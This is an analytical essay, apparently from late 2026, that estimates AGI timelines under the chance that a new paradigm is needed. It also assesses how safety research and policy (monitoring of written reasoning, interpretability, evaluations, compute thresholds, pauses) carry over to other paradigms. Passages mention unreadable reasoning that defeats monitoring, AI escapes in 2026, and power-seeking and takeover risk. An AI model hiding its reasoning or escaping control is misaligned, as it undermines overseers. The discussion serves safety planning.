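Ruthenis made more checkable predictions than most critics. The table scores those in *A Bear Case* as of November 2026.

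| Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 would bring subtle gains and "meaningless benchmark jumps" | GPT-6 Astra nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4 and made large gains on ARC-AGI-3 | Wrong for GPT-6, unless those jumps are meaningless |
| FrontierMath would probably fall by the end of 2025 | The best models still solved less than half of its easier levels then | Wrong, because he expected it too soon |
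| Trained models would fail outside familiar environments | Astra learned unfamiliar games | Wrong for small games |
| Reinforcement learning would not carry over to work that is hard to check | Agents do research engineering, but experts rejected their open-ended papers | Holding so far |
| Reports of AI making discoveries alone would prove misleading | A language model at least twice solved an Erdős problem with little human help | Wrong in mathematics |
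| Longer reasoning would not solve mathematics | Many new results, some unchecked | Undecided, leaning against him |
| Language models would still be only tools in the 2030s | – | Not yet due |

Ruthenis's scepticism looked better in 2025, and his errors come mostly from 2026. jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions every year, found that most of the predictions she collected about 2025 had overestimated progress. One forecaster had put 60% on an OpenAI reasoning model solving a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem that year. Another had expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model got 37.2%. As she notes, people who publish near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so the collection favours sceptics.

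He had also written that solved mathematics might invalidate the rest of his predictions. AI has not solved mathematics, because it hasn't settled most open problems or shown that it can choose which new theories are worth building. But it has made enough progress for his exception to matter. He also doubted that faster checking of conjectures would produce paradigm shifts, and nothing in 2026 has refuted that. His range of 5 to 15 years therefore deserves less confidence than he gave it, and most of the probability removed from that range should go to earlier dates.

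In a comment under the essay, Ruthenis apparently gave a 20% chance that someone could use language models to build a system capable of taking off, which puts the probability of the condition at about 80%. The results of 2026 should lower that number by an amount that depends on how much more likely they were if current methods suffice than if they don't. If they were twice as likely, 80% falls to 67%. If they were four times as likely, it falls to 50%, and if ten times, to 29%. A small ratio is reasonable for the mathematics results, because many critics already expected progress on checkable problems, but the ARC-AGI-3 results justify a larger one.

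Even odds are a fair starting point for whether AGI will need a change as big as the transformer. In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrived before 2035, there was about a 65% chance that language models would have scaled to AGI, or at least to full automation of AI research. Early arrival would itself be evidence that current methods were enough, so his estimate is compatible with a lower overall probability that they suffice, such as 50%.

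### Combining the parts

To fill in the formula for the overall forecast, take these inputs, counting from the end of 2026:

- If current methods suffice, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is 80%.
- If they do not, the discovery time follows Lindy's law with a median of nine years.
- The development lag is either three years or seven.

For AGI to arrive by the end of 2035 with a three-year lag, the discovery has to come within six years, which has a 6/(9 + 6), or 40%, chance. With a seven-year lag, it has to come within two years, which has a 2/(9 + 2), or 18%, chance. If the condition has a 50% chance of being true, the overall chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% with the three-year lag and 49% with the seven-year lag.

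| Probability of the condition | Three-year lag | Seven-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 72% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 80% | 48% | 31% |
| 100% | 40% | 18% |

With even odds and a three-year lag, current methods account for 40 of the 60 percentage points of probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2035. That is a 67% share, close to Greenblatt's 65%.

To see which input matters most, start from even odds and a five-year lag, which give 55%, and change one input at a time.

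| Input | Range | AGI by the end of 2035 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the condition | 20% to 80% | 70% to 41% | 30 points |
| Chance of AGI by then if current methods suffice | 50% to 95% | 40% to 63% | 23 points |
| Median discovery time | 3 to 16 years | 69% to 50% | 19 points |
| Development lag | 2 to 7 years | 62% to 49% | 13 points |

The order of the inputs depends on their ranges, so someone who is sure about the condition but has no idea about the lag would get a different order. The inputs also affect one another. Good results for language models change the forecast in two ways, because results that make the condition less probable usually also make an early date more probable if current methods suffice. The calculation also assumes that nobody has found the new idea yet. A 10% chance that someone already has, perhaps with a JEPA, adds three or four percentage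 points at even odds.

With these inputs, mixing the broad and narrow meanings of "paradigm" makes the overall forecast much too low. Someone who counts continual learning as a new paradigm might put the condition at 75% and the median discovery time at two years. With a three-year lag, the overall chance is 76%. Someone who counts only a successor to deep learning might put the condition at 25% and the median discovery time at 16 years, which gives 67%. Combining the 75% from the broad meaning with the 16 years from the narrow one gives 40%.

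The condition matters even more for earlier dates. A new paradigm with a three-year lag has a 10% chance of producing AGI by the end of 2030, and one with a seven-year lag has no chance. A high probability of AGI by 2030 therefore depends almost entirely on current methods being sufficient.

### Published forecasts

People who study the speed of AI research give the shortest timelines. According to Mother Jones, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote after METR's report that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with the project's new forecast and puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". A year earlier, the middle scenario of Eli Lifland, a member of the project,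 had a superhuman AI researcher arriving in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Fully automated AI research | More likely than not in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 |
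| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The forecasts for 2027 limit how likely it is that a new paradigm is needed. If Mowshowitz means about 40%, and a system that still needs an undiscovered paradigm has almost no chance of arriving within a year, he can give the condition at most about 60%. This limit applies to automated AI research but not necessarily to AGI, because an automated researcher could come first and then find the new paradigm that AGI needs.

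Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Its "general AI system" must also be able to assemble a model car, given suitable robotic hardware, so LeCun's point about robots applies directly. A forecaster who gives even odds that a new paradigm is needed, and assumes a three-year lag if it is, could match the October 2032 median only by giving current methods, if they suffice, about a 76% chance of producing such a system by then.

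The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI strictly, as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its typical expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree that AGI exists before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if so. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although medians from two questions do not combine exactly. On the inputs above, the need for a new paradigm does not by itself justify a forecast that low. Even if AGI certainly needed a new paradigm with a seven-year lag, the chance by the end of 2050 would be 65%. Lowering it to 40% would require a median discovery time of about 25 years, or a much longer lag. The experts also answered before Astra appeared, and the institute says recent test results suggest that the typical expert substantially underestimates progress.

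None of these headline forecasts gives separate estimates of how likely the condition is and how long a new paradigm would take to arrive. The Metaculus and expert medians combine many people's judgements into a single date, which doesn't show how much anyone allowed for a paradigm change. The AI Futures Project uses an explicit model, but it extrapolates measured abilities and the speed-up from automated research, and counts new methods as part of general progress in algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* lists what anyone can anticipate about paradigm shifts as a question for future research. Davidson's calculation that assumes AI is missing several ingredients comes closer to modelling a paradigm shift, but he deliberately left out how good current AI is.

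## How can safety research and policy prepare for both cases?

Safety researchers have to choose which kind of AI to study before anyone knows which kind will become AGI. Methods for monitoring language models matter most if language models become AGI soon. If a different kind of system becomes AGI in 2040, much of that work will have focused on the wrong kind of system. The two cases are roughly equally likely, so ignoring either would be a mistake, and the best division of effort depends on how much of the work would be useful in both.

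### Which research carries over

Of the current safety methods, monitoring written reasoning would carry over worst to a new paradigm. People can read what a language model writes as it reasons and look for signs of deception. Toby Ord calls this an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage, according to podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary of their 2026 interview. Ord thinks that research that makes AI more capable but makes its reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. He would ban reasoning that people cannot monitor, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). A JEPA plans in lists of numbers, so people would have no written reasoning to check. The advantage could also disappear without a new paradigm, since GPT-6 Astra reportedly does some of its reasoning without writing it out.

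Interpretability researchers study a network's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. A finding about one model, such as which pattern of activity goes with lying, may not hold for the next, but the methods are more general. For example, researchers can train a small network, called a probe, to detect a property in the internal numbers of either a language model or a JEPA. Nobody knows whether probes would work on the cortex-like algorithm that Byrnes expects.

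Testers can give the same behavioural tests to any kind of system. But much testing happens before release, when the developer is about to freeze the model's weights. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and figure it out later. Testers would have to keep repeating their tests for as long as such a system was in use.

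Research on designing reward functions, the rules that score a system's behaviour during training, is useful in both cases. Developers already use rewards to train language models, and an agent like Silver's superlearner, which starts without human examples, would depend on them far more. In December 2025, Byrnes published an essay titled *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. LeCun's planner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, but a badly chosen cost can fail in the same way as a badly chosen reward.

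The theory of goals concerns what a trained system will try to do, and why that might differ from what its developers wanted. Its main arguments, such as the claim that many ambitious goals give a system a reason to seek power, do not depend on the transformer. But they are hard to check without a system to test, and good behaviour by language models may be misleading evidence about other kinds of system. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the current paradigm might be unusually safe, because models absorb a deep understanding of human values from text. A system trained from scratch to win at StarCraft would not have that understanding.

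Institutions carry over best to a new paradigm, provided they are not built around today's companies and products. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that ten years ago he did not understand the phrase "AI governance" when someone trying to found the field used it. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and most of what they know about audits, treaties and regulators would still apply to a different kind of AI.

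| Work | Use for a JEPA-style system | Use for a brain-like learner |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | Little, unless it includes a language model | Little |
| Interpretability | Some methods, few findings | Unknown |
| Evaluations | High | High, if testers repeat them |
| Reward function design | Fairly high, applied to costs | High |
| Theory of goals | High, but hard to test | High, but hard to test |
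| Institution building | High | High |

### How early the work has to start

Byrnes argues that serious preparation has to happen while the new paradigm is still obscure and good only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier. Waiting until it looks impressive would leave at most two years to prepare, and he doubts that AI of the new kind could help much in that time. He thinks that by the time it could contribute to safety research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it.

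If the method becomes public, many groups can build it and less time remains to prepare, but if the inventors keep it secret, few safety researchers can study it. In the best outcome Byrnes describes, one group gets far ahead, keeps its algorithm secret and uses its lead for careful testing, which he thinks would gain months at best.

The opposing argument is that people preparing for an unknown system will mostly prepare for the wrong thing. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, calls this problem nearsightedness, because we have a better idea of what will help with AI that comes soon. If 20 people spend the 13 years from 2027 to 2039 on a future paradigm, and only a tenth of their work turns out to be relevant, they will have done 26 useful person-years. If 200 people then work on the real system for two years, they will add 400. The early work would contribute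 more only if those 200 people had less than seven weeks.

That calculation undervalues early work, because newcomers need training and some results depend on earlier ones. Byrnes also doubts that many people would notice the paradigm in time. But the calculation still suggests that early researchers should focus on what would make a later rush productive, such as secure test environments and a group of people who understand reward design.

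Near-term work also has more influence. Forethought notes that many safety researchers work at or with the leading AI companies, which makes those companies more likely to adopt their work. If AGI instead comes from a government project, from China or from an unknown start-up, those connections will help much less. Greenblatt's view of the new paradigm gives another reason to keep working on language models. If its early versions are weak and developers combine them with language models, today's safety methods would apply to part of the system, and researchers could study it before it became dangerous.

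Byrnes believes we can prepare for brain-like AGI by studying brains now. But someone who understood the cortex's algorithm well enough to make it safe might also show others how to build it, and Byrnes himself says that inventing the next paradigm is part of the problem. Work on rewards, goals and test protocols is less risky in this way because it doesn't require knowing that algorithm.

### Dividing the effort

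Cotton-Barratt starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard AI safety is. If the difficulty could be anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. Going from 20 researchers to 40 then helps as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000. The value of a little extra work on a scenario is therefore proportional to:

probability of the scenario × relevance of today's work ÷ total work the problem will receive in time

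He used this to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra hour of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as an hour on the later one.

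A different model, in which work today attracts more work later, favoured the later scenario by about 1.5 to 1. The individual estimates varied so much that taking the lowest answer to each question in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, while taking the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was obviously better by several orders of magnitude, and weakly recommended more attention to early AI.

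The same assumption of diminishing returns can tell a whole field how to split its effort. Let leverage mean how much each doubling of effort improves the outcome if a scenario comes true. The best split leaves an extra hour equally valuable in every scenario, which happens when:

share for a scenario = its probability × its leverage ÷ the sum of probability × leverage over all scenarios

Suppose there is a 60% chance that language models lead to AGI, and safety work is twice as effective in that case because researchers can test real systems and talk to the people building them. Multiplying probability by effectiveness gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for language models and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for a new paradigm, so language models should get 1.2/1.6, or 75%, of the effort.

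| Chance that language models lead to AGI | Half the leverage | Equal leverage | Twice the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 43% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

*The figures are the share of effort that should go to language models, with their leverage relative to the alternative.*

Some work helps in both cases. To identify projects worth choosing over specialised work, researchers can rate how useful a project is in each case compared with work designed for that case alone, then add the two ratings. If effort is already split in the best way between the two kinds of specialised work, a project is worth choosing over either when its total is above 1. A reward-design project that was 70% as useful in both cases would score 1.4, while a study of one language model's quirks with no other use would score 1.

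AI safety and governance work is probably far from a 75–25 split between language models and other paradigms. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guessed that over 95% of people in the field expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. If 95% of the effort goes to that case and the right share is 75%, an extra hour on the alternative is worth about six times as much as an extra hour on language models. By this estimate, people now neglect AI from other paradigms, whereas Cotton-Barratt's worry in 2015 was that they were neglecting early AI.

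The sixfold advantage would shrink if many more people worked on the alternative later, because the formula counts all the work done before AGI arrives. Forethought assumes a movement concerned with AI risk could keep growing by 10–25% a year, which would make it 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years. But if Byrnes is right that the new paradigm will look irrelevant until the end, most of the movement's members will still be studying language models.

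Forethought's estimates, which it calls rough, compare dates. Its two estimators judged that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if companies fully automate AI research by 2035 rather than by 2027. By this estimate, a researcher should focus on the 2027 scenario only if she can reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in it than in the 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start immediately could plausibly do this. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035 because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully before 2028. The estimators add that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

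Ord's median forecast for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its value. By that reasoning, there is time to train new researchers in reward design or the theory of goals. Ord also thinks people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against early AI and may undervalue slow projects, while governments do too little to prepare for early AI.

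### Rules based on training compute

The EU and three American states use training compute to decide which AI models need the closest supervision. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

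Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI, about 2 × 10²² operations, is 1/500 of the EU threshold and 1/5,000 of the American one. At the rental price used earlier, that much computing would cost about $30,000. Even a method that needed as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime would fall below both thresholds. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover Byrnes's system would also cover a huge number of harmless projects. Only a handful of language models exceed the current American threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

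Compute thresholds would work better if the new method first became powerful on a large cluster, as Greenblatt expects, or if a leading company quickly scaled it up, as Alexander expects in Astral Codex Ten. The rules might then apply to the powerful version of the method, though not to its discovery.

California's SB 53 might not apply to an agent that learned everything in a simulator, even if its training run was huge. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only foundation models, which it defines partly as models "trained on a broad data set". Lawyers could argue about whether an agent trained in a simulator meets that definition.

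Lawmakers know that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it "one of the relevant approximations". The rest of the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that regulators should adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed. A state department must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

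| Trigger | Current use | Would it catch a small team with a cheap method? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU and three states | No | Better algorithms need less of it |
| Capability | EU, alongside compute | Yes, if someone tests the system | Nobody knows the result before training |
| Company revenue | States, for heavier duties | No | Investment does not count as revenue |
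| Incidents | California, for covered models | Only if the rule covered every model | The harm may already have happened |

A rule triggered by a system's capabilities fits the danger best. The European Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, as EY (2025) explains. But the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute used, all of which could be small for a brain-like system. Officials would also have to know that the system existed. California's reviewers must also consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will apply to them, which is easy with a compute threshold but nearly impossible with a capability trigger.

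A threshold based on company size, measured by revenue, is simple to check, but it would mainly cover companies that regulators already watch. It would miss AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, for example, because money from investors is not revenue. A threshold based on research spending would cover both, but it would still miss a university group.

Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody predicted. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It encourages but does not require reports on models below the compute threshold. Requiring reports on all models would help if weaker versions of a new system cause smaller accidents first. It would help much less if Byrnes is right that superintelligence may arrive while developers are still testing.

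### What a pause would do to research on alternatives

A pause on large training runs would stop companies from making larger language models, but it would not affect small experiments. Byrnes thinks those experiments are the path to AGI, as researchers play with toy models and publish the results. He worries that these researchers can exploit campaigns against language models by presenting themselves as allies who also dislike language models. Almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness", and he considers them sincere but mistaken.

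A pause on scaling might speed up work on alternatives to language models, because a legal limit on scale could push companies towards them, as Alexander expects a technical limit to do. If effort on alternatives stayed the same as in the past, Lindy's law gives a 36% chance of finding an advance the size of the transformer during a five-year pause. If researchers moving over from language models doubled that effort, the chance would rise to 53%.

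But finding the idea is only one step toward AGI. If the new method needed a large cluster to become dangerous, as in Greenblatt's account, the pause would delay it too. A pause would also slow improvements in AI systems that help with research, and it would give safety researchers more time if current methods suffice. So someone who sees a 50% chance that they do could reasonably support a pause even while sharing Byrnes's worry. The argument for a pause is much weaker for someone who, like Byrnes, is nearly certain that language models will not reach AGI.

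Campaigners could try to solve the problem by talking about AGI in general. Byrnes imagines them replying that people warned about AGI in general for decades, and almost nobody listened until they could see language models for themselves. He admits he has no good answer to this. A campaign could still use language models as its example while asking for limits on any system with dangerous abilities, which would make it harder for builders of other systems to claim its support.

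Directly restricting the small experiments looks hopeless. Byrnes calls regulating toy models "a hell of an ask", and recalls that when the United States restricted exports of an algorithm, it spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

### Measures that make sense in both cases

Governments could take two measures without having to predict which paradigm will produce AGI. They could require every AI developer to report serious incidents, whatever its method or the size of its model. They could also protect employees who report dangers, since someone inside a small laboratory may be the only person able to warn others. Connecticut has already passed rules on internal risk reports and whistleblowers, according to Tam.

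Byrnes suggests that governments announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. He expects this to help only slightly, but it would take little effort. It would matter most if one group got a new method working and needed to persuade its rivals to slow down.

Secure test environments are useful for any AI that can act on its own, and the escapes of 2026 showed that companies need better ones for language models anyway. Regulators also need staff who read about more than the leading products. In the EU, a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model that deserves closer attention, so an obscure system has some chance of being noticed. The panel can use that power well only if some members follow research outside language models.

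Lawmakers should leave themselves room to change the rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) favours starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker objected to a federal proposal to override state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI". If Byrnes is right, a new paradigm could attract notice and reach superintelligence before such a provision expired.
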